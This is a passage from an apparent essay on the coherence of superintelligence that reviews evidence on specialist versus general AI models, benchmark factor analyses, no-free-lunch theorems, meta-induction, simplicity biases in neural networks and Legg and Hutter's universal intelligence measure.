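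Training a language model to specialise in one task can make it worse at others. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks, such as judging the mood of a text and translating it. For each pair, researchers took a model that had already learned from a large body of text and trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on one of the tasks. The model generally got worse at the other task, and it lost more when the two tasks relied on more of the same parts of the network. Freezing those parts during fine-tuning preserved some of the ability the model would have lost.

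The type of training also matters. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning on a single task improved performance on that task by 4.0 per cent on average and reduced performance on the others by 5.1 per cent. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the trained task by 6.8 per cent and on the others by 2.3 per cent. The tasks were all in mathematics, science and programming, so the gain might not extend to less similar tasks. But supervised fine-tuning caused interference between these same tasks, so the interference cannot depend on the tasks alone.

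Both experiments trained an existing model on one task and then tested it on the others. Developers who want a general model can keep examples of every task in the training data, which should reduce the damage.

### Hard planning problems

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that much of what people mean by "do anything" comes down to planning, and that planning is intractable in the worst case. The second claim is a theorem. Even when actions and goals have simple formal descriptions, no known method solves every planning problem in a reasonable time. A specialist can avoid the worst cases by accepting only problems whose structure makes them easier to solve.

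The theorem applies to every solver, including people and teams of specialists, so it doesn't favour one kind over another. A general system doesn't need a single method that works everywhere. It can recognise that a problem has helpful structure and use a method that exploits it. Schools do this when they draw up a timetable each year, even though timetabling is intractable in the worst case.

### Experts inside one network

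Many large language models use a *mixture of experts*, a network made of many smaller sub-networks, the experts, with a router that sends each fragment of text to only a few of them. Goldfeder and colleagues treat this design as an acknowledgement that uniformly shared parameters have limits. But a system that contains specialists is still one system, so the example supports their opponents' view as much as theirs. They allow for this when they write that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will fall short of a protein specialist "unless it internally recovers specialization".

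The experts also divide the work less by subject than their name suggests. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, tracked routing in three models on MMLU, an exam that covers dozens of school and university subjects. A small group of experts, which they call a "standing committee", received most of the routing whatever the subject. This group handled grammar and the structure of reasoning, while the other experts supplied specific knowledge.

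*RouterInterp* (2026) compares how often each expert receives text from a given source, such as a particular kind of document, with how common that source is overall. For most experts the two figures are close, which the paper attributes to each expert covering many tiny, scattered topics. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) adds that experts must specialise to some extent, because experts that all did the same thing would waste parameters, but that their specialisms need not match categories people recognise. This evidence suggests that general models share much of their machinery across subjects rather than containing a separate specialist for each.

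### A programming specialist and its successor

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialised OpenAI system with a later general one. The specialised system was built from o1, a general model that reasons at length before answering. This model reached a rating of 1673 on CodeForces, a website for programming contests, which put it ahead of 89 per cent of competitors. OpenAI then trained o1 further on hard programming problems and designed a procedure for the International Olympiad in Informatics, where each entrant may submit up to 50 solutions per problem. The resulting system, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted programs from the highest-ranked ones.

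The extra training raised the rating to 1807, and the full procedure raised it to 2214. At the 2024 olympiad, under contest rules, o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points, close to the middle of the field. Submitting 50 of its programs chosen at random would have earned 156 points on average.

OpenAI later tested o3, a general model with more reinforcement learning and no procedure designed for olympiads.

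| System | Design | CodeForces rating | Score at the 2024 olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | General | 1673 | Not given |
| o1-ioi | o1 with extra programming training and a hand-designed procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | General, with more training | 2724 | 395.64 |

The threshold for a gold medal was about 360 points. During training, o3 had also learned a version of the specialist's tricks, such as writing a slow, simple program to check the answers of a fast one.

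The budgets were far from equal. OpenAI trained o3 with much more computing power than o1, used more recent data for the version tested on the olympiad, and ran that test after the contest was over. A specialist built from o3 might have beaten o3, as o1-ioi had beaten o1. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. A general model, gpt-oss-120b, reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 olympiad using a similar procedure of generating many solutions, grouping them and ranking them.

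Goldfeder and colleagues respond to o3's success by distinguishing knowledge of a domain from focus on it. They accept the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, that methods which scale with computing power tend to beat methods based on human knowledge of a domain. The hand-designed procedure became unnecessary with o3, but nobody tested a system with o3's resources that trained only on programming. The comparison therefore does not refute their claim about equal budgets, though it does show that a specialist's lead over general models can vanish within months when budgets are growing.

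### Planners against language models

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran a more even comparison on 360 new problems in eight planning domains. The specialists were three classical planners, programs that only search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Two of them had won tracks of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The language models could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

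Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, and the best planner solved 234. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from a few years earlier, had solved none. Results differed greatly between domains, each of which had 45 problems.

| Domain | Best of the three planners | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 |
| Childsnack | 31 | 44 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 |
| Rovers | 34 | 16 |
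| Sokoban | 22 | 15 |
| Spanner | 38 | 45 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 |

The language model and the planners each win four domains. Somebody who knew which planner to use in each domain would solve at least 253 problems with planners alone. A language model that could also run the planners would do better than either alone, solving at least 282. It could try its own plan and all three planners on every problem, then keep any plan that a program confirmed was correct.

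Language models get some help from the names of objects and actions, so Corrêa and colleagues replaced these with random strings. Gemini's total fell to 231, while the planners were unaffected. Gemini often recognised familiar puzzles such as Sokoban despite the random names, so its training may still have helped it. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total than it had with the original names.

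The divided-resources argument is much stronger when computing power and energy are taken into account. The planners run on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and often finish in seconds, whereas the language models need large clusters of specialised chips and orders of magnitude more energy. With equal computing resources, the planners would easily outperform the language models. They also keep a clear lead when the task is to find the shortest plan rather than any plan that works.

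### Medicine and proteins

Studies of medical AI give mixed results. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tests whether models can appraise biomedical research articles. Some models with extra biomedical training scored about the same as the general models they came from, and several scored lower. On the psychiatric tasks in *PsychiatryBench* (2025), the specialised model MedGemma averaged 78.5 per cent, just behind the general models Gemini 2.5 Pro (80.2) and DeepSeek-R1 (80.4). This is a good result for a specialist with limited resources, since MedGemma is much smaller than either. It did best at classification and recall, and scored well below the leading general models at planning patients' care.

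*Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) compares general models, which interpret images as well as text, with specialist medical ones. After a little extra training on medical data, the general models often matched or beat the specialists. The extra training is itself a form of specialisation, but a general model needs only a little of it.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), practising US doctors compared answers to real clinical questions without knowing which tool had produced them. The results contrast with an earlier finding that general tools beat specialised ones. The study was designed around the needs of doctors who already use a specialised AI platform, so its questions may suit such tools. The general models might also have done better with prompts tuned to each of them.

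Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a winning specialist is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. They give no comparison with a general system, but nobody should expect a language model working unaided to match a program built for this one problem. A general system could instead run AlphaFold, as biologists do, and decide how to use the predicted shape.

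Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building the strongest specialists and combining them where necessary. Much then depends on whether the combination counts as one system. If a single model understands the goal, chooses the tools and interprets their results, it resembles a scientist with a laboratory. If people have connected separate programs that have no information about one another, the result is more like the companies that Bostrom declines to call intellects.

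### How far benchmark scores rise together

Models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at programming too. We might expect the opposite if capacity spent on one task were simply lost to the others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how the same models rank on pairs of benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that the models come in the same order on both benchmarks and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

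Another way to measure this is to find the first principal component, the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, it captures about half of the variance. Every benchmark has a positive weight in it, so a model with a high value tends to do well on all of them.

The share of variance that one component explains varies a great deal with the data. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it was 90 per cent among 19 models on five benchmarks. The usual figure for human intelligence tests is 40 to 60 per cent. On a set of four benchmarks, the share was 92 per cent for models from early 2023 to March 2024 and 64 per cent for those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. Krakauer warns that the last group,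 with only four models, is too small to confirm a second factor. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, other studies have found one, two or three factors, and their results differ mainly because they used different models and too narrow a range of benchmarks.

Part of the correlation arises because later models have more training and do better at almost everything, so scores on any two benchmarks that span several years will tend to correlate. Epoch AI acknowledges this limitation of its figures. The sample also consists mostly of general-purpose models, and Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may score low on its general index despite being very capable in its field.

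Tasks can compete for resources even when performance on them is positively correlated across models. Households that spend more on housing also tend to spend more on holidays, because they have higher incomes, although each household must give up some holidays to pay for a bigger house. Similarly, comparing models with very different budgets can hide a trade-off that each developer faces. The figures suggest that differences in total budget have so far mattered more than differences in how developers divide it.

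There is slight evidence of this division. After the first component, Epoch AI found a second, of borderline statistical significance. Models score high on it if they are relatively good at tasks that involve operating software and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports the same pattern across most generations of Claude, but the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. It was within one point on the index for two later models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

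Epoch AI describes two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs many tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve each one. Anthropic's focus on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, which Epoch AI counts as weak evidence for the contingent world. Epoch AI doubts that anything in principle prevents developers from covering every task even in a contingent world, but they would have to pay for each improvement separately, which they could do only while investment kept growing.

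## How anyone could know which tasks the world will pose

Paid jobs, school exams and programming contests all consist of tasks that people have already met. A claim that a machine is superintelligent also covers tasks that nobody has met yet. Neither Bostrom nor Good had in mind a system that outperformed every human at the work of 2026 but failed at the work of 2036. So anyone who restricts the definition of superintelligence to the tasks of the actual world has to predict future tasks from past ones. That is itself a learning problem, and a no-free-lunch theorem applies to it.

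### Learning from earlier problems

The theorem for a single problem showed that a learner needs an inductive bias from outside the data. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a corollary that experience with earlier problems cannot be the ultimate source of this bias. Past success with straight lines, for example, cannot be the ultimate reason people prefer a straight line to a contrived cubic.

The proof reuses the earlier count, with the problem's number (first, second, third and so on) as the input and the whole function that solves it as the output. If each problem is a function from n inputs to k outputs, it has kⁿ possible solutions. Suppose a learner will face N problems and has already seen the complete solutions to m of them. There are k^((N − m)n) ways to fill in the remaining solutions, and each possible solution to the next problem appears in exactly k^((N − m − 1)n) of them. The solved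 problems therefore favour no solution to the next one.

Suppose a searcher will face ten rows of three boxes, where each box is empty or holds one coin. In each of the first four rows, only the right-hand box holds a coin. There are 8⁶ = 262,144 ways to fill the other six rows, and each of the eight possible arrangements of the fifth row appears in 8⁵ = 32,768 of them. If all these ways are equally likely, the first four rows give the searcher no reason to start on the right in the fifth.

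Perhaps evolution supplied the bias, rather than anybody's own experience. Ebtekar and colleagues think evolution is a good model of learning that starts from ignorance, since the microbes of billions of years ago presumably knew very little. In their toy model, each creature in an infinite population has genes that fix a function from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Each day brings one number, and only the creatures whose function returns it unchanged survive. The first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11.

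If the original population contains every possible function in equal proportions, one creature in 19 survives each day, which leaves one in 6,859 after three days. When a new number, 0, arrives on the fourth day, again one in 19 of the remaining creatures survives. Selection has removed the creatures that gave wrong answers to 4, 8 and 11, but that has no bearing on how the others answer 0.

A modest bias at the start changes the result. Suppose one creature in a thousand begins with genes that return every number unchanged, and the rest have random functions. After three days these creatures make up 87 per cent of the population, and about 88 per cent of the population survives the fourth day. But the bias helps only if the same rule keeps giving the right answers. If the right answers instead follow the contrived cubic, which also leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, the first three days go as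 before. On the fourth day the right answer for 0 is 9, and fewer than 1 per cent survive.

Ebtekar and colleagues point out that real evolution cannot have started with all functions in equal proportions. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so functions that a simple circuit can compute turn up more often than others. This suggests where living things got their first bias, but it does not show that the bias will continue to help them.

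### Following the methods with the best record

*In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz 2023) defends a way of choosing between methods that assumes nothing about the future. Ordinary induction projects patterns in past events into the future. Schurz's *meta-induction* instead evaluates the track records of all available prediction methods, whether scientific or claimed to be clairvoyant, and uses those methods' predictions to make its own.

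The simplest version copies whichever method has done best so far, and it can fail badly. Suppose two forecasters, Ann and Bob, always contradict each other, and whichever one the copier follows is wrong that day. On day one the scores are level, so the copier follows Ann, and Bob is right. On day two Bob is ahead, so the copier follows him, and Ann is right. If this pattern continues, the copier is wrong every day, even though each forecaster is right on half of the days.

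Schurz recommends a version that predicts a weighted average of all the methods' predictions, with weights that grow exponentially with past success. In this example it would hover near 50 per cent each day and score about a half. For m methods and n predictions, each scored from 0 to 1, its average score falls short of the best method's by at most

1.77 × √(ln m / n)

With ten methods, the gap is at most 0.27 after 100 predictions, 0.085 after 1,000 and 0.027 after 10,000. The bound holds for every possible sequence of events, including one chosen by an adversary. It covers only methods whose predictions the meta-inductivist can see, which is how Schurz avoids contradicting Putnam's proof that there is no best learning machine. If every available method predicts badly, the bound guarantees only that meta-induction will come close to the best of them.

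Schurz uses this result to justify ordinary induction. He argues that mathematics justifies meta-induction, which in turn justifies favouring scientific methods because they have the best record among the methods people can use.

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, denies that this solves Hume's problem. Meta-induction is itself a rule that turns data into predictions, so, like every other rule, it is wrong half the time on average over all possible sequences of 0s and 1s. The bound is compatible with this because it compares two methods on the same sequence, while the theorem compares their averages over all sequences. Meta-induction can beat a poor method by a lot on a few sequences and lose to it very slightly on a great many. This is a head-to-head distinction, like the one between the two orders of searching the boxes, and Wolpert says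 that conventional Bayesian decision theory gives no reason to prefer a method because of it.

He adds that the guarantee is weak for science as people practise it. Scientists compare only a few theories at a time and rarely switch between them, whereas the theorems concern a predictor that updates after every observation.

Wolpert also shows how a perverse method can beat a sensible one. Suppose a learner has seen five labels, all 1, and must predict five more. It can use one of two rules, predicting either the most common label so far or the least common. Cross-validation picks the first rule and predicts 1. Anti-cross-validation, which picks the rule that tested worst, predicts 0. If the remaining labels are all 0, anti-cross-validation gets all five right and cross-validation gets none. So no method is guaranteed to succeed whenever some other method would.

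Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, accepts the example but says that it works only while the sensible method has no access to the perverse method's results. If the labels arrive one at a time and the perverse method is among the candidates, a meta-inductivist will soon give the perverse method most of the weight.

Schurz's main reply is that people should not rule out from the start the only sequences on which intelligent methods can succeed. Weighting every infinite sequence equally does this, because each digit then behaves like a coin toss, and the sequences on which any method does lastingly better than chance have a total probability of zero. There are nevertheless uncountably many of them, such as all the sequences with a 1 in every second place.

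The two also disagree about Wolpert's version of the theorem that averages over every possible weighting. Schurz says that it implicitly assumes equal weights. He is right, because the average of all possible weightings of the sequences gives each sequence the same weight. But his illustration does not support this. He averages over every possible bias of a coin and notes that heads then has a probability of one half. This is true of the first flip, but this average leads to Laplace's rule, which revises the probability of heads after each flip.

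Meta-induction partly supports the restricted definition of superintelligence. A machine with access to human forecasters' predictions can include them among its candidates, and the bound then keeps it from falling far behind the best forecaster over a long series of predictions, whatever happens. But no bound of this kind could ensure that the machine will do much better than the forecasters, because that depends on whether the world contains patterns that the machine can find and people cannot.

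### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) say in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* that debates about the theorems share a doubtful assumption with Hume, that inductive methods must be backed by a general principle that the world is suited to induction.

The argument begins with algorithms that take only data as input. Suppose someone predicts each morning whether that day's oatmeal will be tasty, using only the results from previous days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 2⁷ = 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in exactly one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one.

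Many standard algorithms, however, take a second input, a *model*, which is a set of candidate rules that the user supplies. One such algorithm picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the data. If the user supplies the straight lines on the 19-hour clock, and the true function is one of them, two observations are enough to identify it, and an algorithm that picked the worst-fitting line would be wrong. Given the model, then, there is a good reason to prefer the best fit to the worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend cross-validation in the same way against anti-cross-validation, which picks the candidate with the worst score.

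The theorems still apply to the choice of model. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) states that a method can be justified relative to a model, but that no model has an absolute justification.

Claims about superintelligence can take the same form. When engineers certify a bridge for lorries of up to 40 tonnes, the certificate is informative even though it does not show that only such lorries will cross. Similarly, tests can support the claim that a machine greatly outperforms people at certain kinds of tasks, drawn in a certain way. Whether the world will pose those kinds of tasks is a separate question that requires evidence about the world.

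### Evidence that real data are simple

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real datasets have low Kolmogorov complexity and that neural networks favour such data. If all datasets were equally likely, simple ones would be extremely rare, because fewer than one bit string in 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself.

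Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, but the size of a compressed file plus the program that unpacks it is an upper limit. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes and one of recorded speech to 8.36 gigabytes. When they shuffled the data first, the files came to 836.7 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes. Order therefore accounts for much of the structure that this compression program can detect in the text, and for less of it in the audio. If all text datasets with the same uncompressed size as the reviews were equally likely, the chance of one that compresses so well would be below 10^(−1,292,913,987).

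Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether the labels in a dataset are simple given the inputs. With two equally common labels, storing each one takes one bit. If a trained network gives the right label a probability of 90 per cent, storing it takes only about 0.15 bits, though the size of the network then counts towards the total. For most of the tabular datasets tested, and for two standard image collections, small networks compressed the labels well below their uncompressed size, which would be practically impossible if the labels were random.

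Another experiment tested whether a network's bias is useful outside the field it was designed for. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into images with one pixel per column, and trained a small image-recognition network on them. Neighbouring pixels were no more related than distant ones, but the network still predicted well on new cases. A mathematical bound based only on how far the trained network could be compressed accounted for most of its success.

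Their tests of language models used number sequences generated by short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. Versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, gave a sequence exponentially lower probability as the shortest formula for it grew longer, and the largest version favoured simple sequences more strongly than the smallest.

This preference could come from the text the models were trained on, so Goldblum and colleagues also examined GPT-2, an earlier model, before any training. They generated sequences of 100 binary symbols and measured the length of the shortest block that produces each sequence when repeated.

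| Source of the sequences | Average length of the shortest block |
|---|---|
| Random symbols | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 before training (three sizes) | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| GPT-2 after training, smallest size | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 after training, middle size | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 after training, largest size | 46.34 |

With 100,000 sequences from each source, the difference between the untrained models and random symbols is far too consistent to be chance, but it is tiny. On this measure, nearly all of the preference came from training, which is learning from past data. The untrained networks' bias was easier to see in sequences of ten symbols, where they produced the most repetitive sequences exponentially more often than complex ones.

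Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether one learner can replace several. They blended the outputs of GoogLeNet, a small image network that does well on small collections of pictures, and ViT, a large one that does well on big collections. They added a penalty for relying on ViT. The percentages below are the share of test images each system labelled correctly.

| System | CIFAR-10 (small) | CIFAR-100 (small) | ImageNet (large) |
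|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.84 | 75.16 | 69.78 |
| ViT | 72.02 | 48.14 | 81.07 |
| Blend | 93.86 | 71.99 | 81.09 |

The blend matches the better network on two collections and loses about three points on the third. It works because, with enough data, the evidence for the larger network can outweigh the preference for the simpler one.

More recently, Mingard and colleagues (2025) have argued in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that the networks' preference for simple functions is built in. Ebtekar and colleagues count this paper among the signs that modern networks favour functions with short programs. They also describe a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that, in a network with many units in each layer, a disproportionate share of the possible settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Someone who tried settings at random until one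 fitted the data would therefore tend to find a simple function. Ebtekar and colleagues caution that a narrow network is not quite the same as a short program, and that nobody yet knows whether the bias extends to all short programs.

### From past structure to future tasks

These experiments are good evidence that the datasets people have collected so far are far from random, and that one kind of learner can exploit structure in many of them. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove mathematically that other datasets will be similar. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that any appeal to a method's past success falls back into the problem their corollary describes. To conclude that the next dataset will be compressible because earlier ones were, we have to assume that the next one resembles the earlier ones, which is what we wanted to establish. They propose a bias towards whatever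 a learner's existing information makes easy to describe, and prove that no realistic rival will do much better, but they don't prove that its predictions will be right.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon showed why induction's past success cannot justify trusting it, in an argument that Schurz repeats. Someone who always expects the future to be the opposite of the past has nearly always been wrong, but by her own rule this is a reason to expect her predictions to succeed from now on. Her reasoning is circular, and so is that of someone who trusts induction because it has worked.

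Statistical guarantees have the same gap. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if a developer tested 100 million models on 20,000 held-back cases and chose the best, the chosen model's error rate on new cases would, with 99 per cent probability, be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the held-back cases. The calculation assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the held-back ones, which no test on the held-back cases could confirm.

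The objection is therefore sound as a point about how we could prove that a machine fits the definition of superintelligence, but it doesn't make the definition incoherent. "The tallest person alive in 2100" is a clear description, although nobody knows whom it will fit. Likewise, there can be a fact about whether a machine would greatly outperform people at the tasks the world will pose, even if nobody can prove in advance which tasks those are.

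This difficulty is not special to superintelligence. Doctors who prescribe a drug assume that future patients will resemble those in the trials. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) say in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that we can never completely validate a scientific hypothesis, because it generalises from locally observed patterns. Sceptics about superintelligence rely on induction too. Hoel's principle that adapting to one job reduces ability at others generalises from past organisms and machines. If past tasks were no guide to future ones, we would also have no reason to expect humans to outperform chimpanzees tomorrow.

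Even if the world stays orderly, the tasks people face change, and a very capable machine would change them faster. Results on today's tasks may therefore be a poor guide to performance on the tasks that matter in ten years. This is a reason to test systems on new kinds of task and to measure how quickly they learn, as Chollet and Goldfeder and colleagues recommend. A system that learns quickly does not need future tasks to resemble today's, but, like people, it does need them to have some structure that its inductive bias lets it find.

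## The simplicity-weighted universal intelligence measure

Nobody can prove in advance which tasks the world will pose. One way around the difficulty is to count every environment that a program could generate and give the simpler ones more weight. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, built their measure, Υ, this way. They start from the informal statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn each part of it into mathematics:

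Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ on the reference machine. The sum covers every computable environment.

### Actions and rewards

In each round, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's policy gives a probability for each possible action, given everything that has happened so far, and the environment does the same for each possible observation and reward.

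Legg and Hutter's example is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation and the winnings are the reward. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If each coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads come up in 64 per cent of rounds, and an intelligent player would notice this and switch to guessing two.

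The agent learns its goal only through the reward. Legg and Hutter chose this design because not every possible agent can understand a goal explained in words, whereas even a dog can learn a trick from treats.

Which of two agents earns more can depend on how many rounds we count. Suppose a hasty agent earns 0.9 a round, while an explorer earns 0.2 a round for 80 rounds and then 1 a round. After 100 rounds the hasty agent has 90 and the explorer 36, but after 1,000 rounds the hasty agent has 900 and the explorer 936. Researchers usually handle this by shrinking later rewards at a fixed rate, but at 5 per cent a round an agent plans only about 20 rounds ahead, and Legg and Hutter did not want a definition with an adjustable rate. Instead, they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The coin game qualifies if a correct guess in round k earns 2⁻ᵏ, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8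 + … never exceeds 1. With fair coins, a player who always guesses one head can then expect a total of 1/2, and a player who always guesses two heads can expect 1/4.

Legg and Hutter require only that an environment's probabilities be computable, so a computable environment can still behave randomly. For example, a short program can give heads a probability of one half, even though no program can predict the tosses of a fair coin.

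### Why shorter programs weigh more

Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight, so Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program. An environment whose shortest program has ten bits gets a weight of 1/1,024, the probability of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit.

These weights add up to at most 1. The reference machine accepts only programs that mark their own end, so no program is the beginning of another. If 1 is a program, for example, then 10 and 11 are not. A series of coin tosses can therefore begin with at most one program, so the probabilities of all the programs add up to at most 1, a result called Kraft's inequality. An agent's expected total reward in each environment is between 0 and 1, so its score is too.

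Suppose that on some machine environment A has K = 1 and environment B has K = 3. Their weights are 1/2 and 1/8.

| Environment | Weight | Agent 1's expected reward | Agent 2's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | 0.4625 | 0.1625 |

With equal weights, both agents would average 0.5. Agent 1 scores higher because it does well in the simpler environment. Agent 2 trails by 0.3, and the other environments on this machine have a combined weight of at most 3/8 (0.375), so it could still overtake Agent 1 only if it led by more than 0.8 on average across all of them.

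Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already reward people for using it, for example by marking 10 as the right way to continue 2, 4, 6, 8.

An intelligent choice can still fail. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "yes or no?" For the first twelve notes, he hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it if the player says no. At the thirteenth, a sensible player says yes, and the stranger shoots them. A player not intelligent enough to see the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards the sensible player on average, so they give more weight to simple environments, where patterns usually continue.

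The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not on how hard it is to do well there. An environment might take a very long program to describe and still give the full reward whatever the agent does.

### How simple agents score

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would do very well in the chess environment, but Legg and Hutter expect it to have a very low Υ, because that environment has little weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They expect a higher score for a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation.

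This learner misses some easy patterns. Suppose an environment has two buttons and rewards the agent only for pressing a different one from last time. The learner's table does not record its previous action, so it cannot learn to alternate, while an agent whose table covers the last two rounds can.

An agent can improve further by planning ahead. At a playground slide, an agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. In round k, resting gives a reward of 2^(−k−4) and sliding down gives 2^(−k). Over the first two rounds, resting gives 1/32 + 1/64 = 3/64, while climbing and then sliding gives 1/4, more than five times as much. An agent that considers only the next reward rests every time.

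Each of these learners can exploit the patterns the previous one could, plus others, so Legg and Hutter expect Υ to rise at each step. They argue this informally, and say that for more complex agents it is usually hard to prove which one scores higher. They also wonder whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in processing information from human senses.

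Υ does not depend on how much computing power an agent uses, whereas Majumdar's definition fixes a computing budget. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They accept that an agent that looked up every answer in an impossibly large table would score as high as one that worked the answers out.

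### AIXI and why nobody can compute Υ

AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined earlier, starts by giving each environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)). It lowers the weights of environments that fit its observations badly, and always chooses the action with the highest expected future reward under the updated weights. Υ is the expected reward under the same starting weights, so no policy can score higher than AIXI.

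In the two-environment example, the agent presses one button, once. In A the left button gives a reward of 0.9 and the right button 0.1, and in B the rewards are swapped. Agent 1 presses left and Agent 2 presses right. A version of AIXI that considered only these two environments would calculate an expected reward of 0.4625 for left and 0.1625 for right, which are the two agents' scores, and press left. If a lamp glowed green in A and red in B before the choice, this version of AIXI would press left on green and right on red and score 0.5625, the maximum possible.

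AIXI's first place is not evidence that Υ measures intelligence, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from a ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations. Theorems about what AIXI achieves are better evidence. Legg and Hutter cite a proof that AIXI's performance converges to the optimum in any environment where a general agent can reach it.

No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because K is not computable. To prove that a program is the shortest one that produces some object, we would have to show that no shorter program produces it. Some of the shorter programs may still be running however long we wait, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a given program will ever stop.

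Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. They compare Υ with a definition of randomness that counts a sequence as random if no much shorter program can produce it. Nobody can fully check whether a sequence meets this definition. But if we defined randomness as passing a fixed list of statistical tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all.

### How much the unequal weights gain

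Some critics have argued that the no-free-lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter answered that the theorem does not apply, because it weights all problems equally. They allowed that some more general theorem might limit the scores of computable agents, though they knew of none.

Unequal weights could still make only a tiny difference. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, examined how large the difference is for prediction. Their learner must label a fixed number k of inputs as 0 or 1 after seeing the labels of all the others. They proved that, with enough inputs and weights that favour short programs, some algorithm does better than the even chance that equal weights allow.

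The proof relies on the function that labels everything 1. A very short program computes it, so its weight stays above some fixed number δ however many inputs there are. The algorithm predicts 1 if every label it has seen is 1, and otherwise follows a rule that does no worse than chance. Only 2ᵏ − 1 other functions also label every seen input 1, and their weights shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. If the constant function has a weight of 0.01 and the others have a total weight of 0.001, the average error is below 0.496. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak".

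They get much better performance from an algorithm that picks the simplest function consistent with its training data, but it needs well-chosen data. Suppose the inputs are the sixteen four-digit binary numbers from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first digit. If the algorithm sees only the first eight numbers, all labeled 0, the simplest function that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight. If coin tosses decide which numbers it sees, it will probably find the true rule. The algorithm is an ideal, because no computer can verify that it has found the simplest function.

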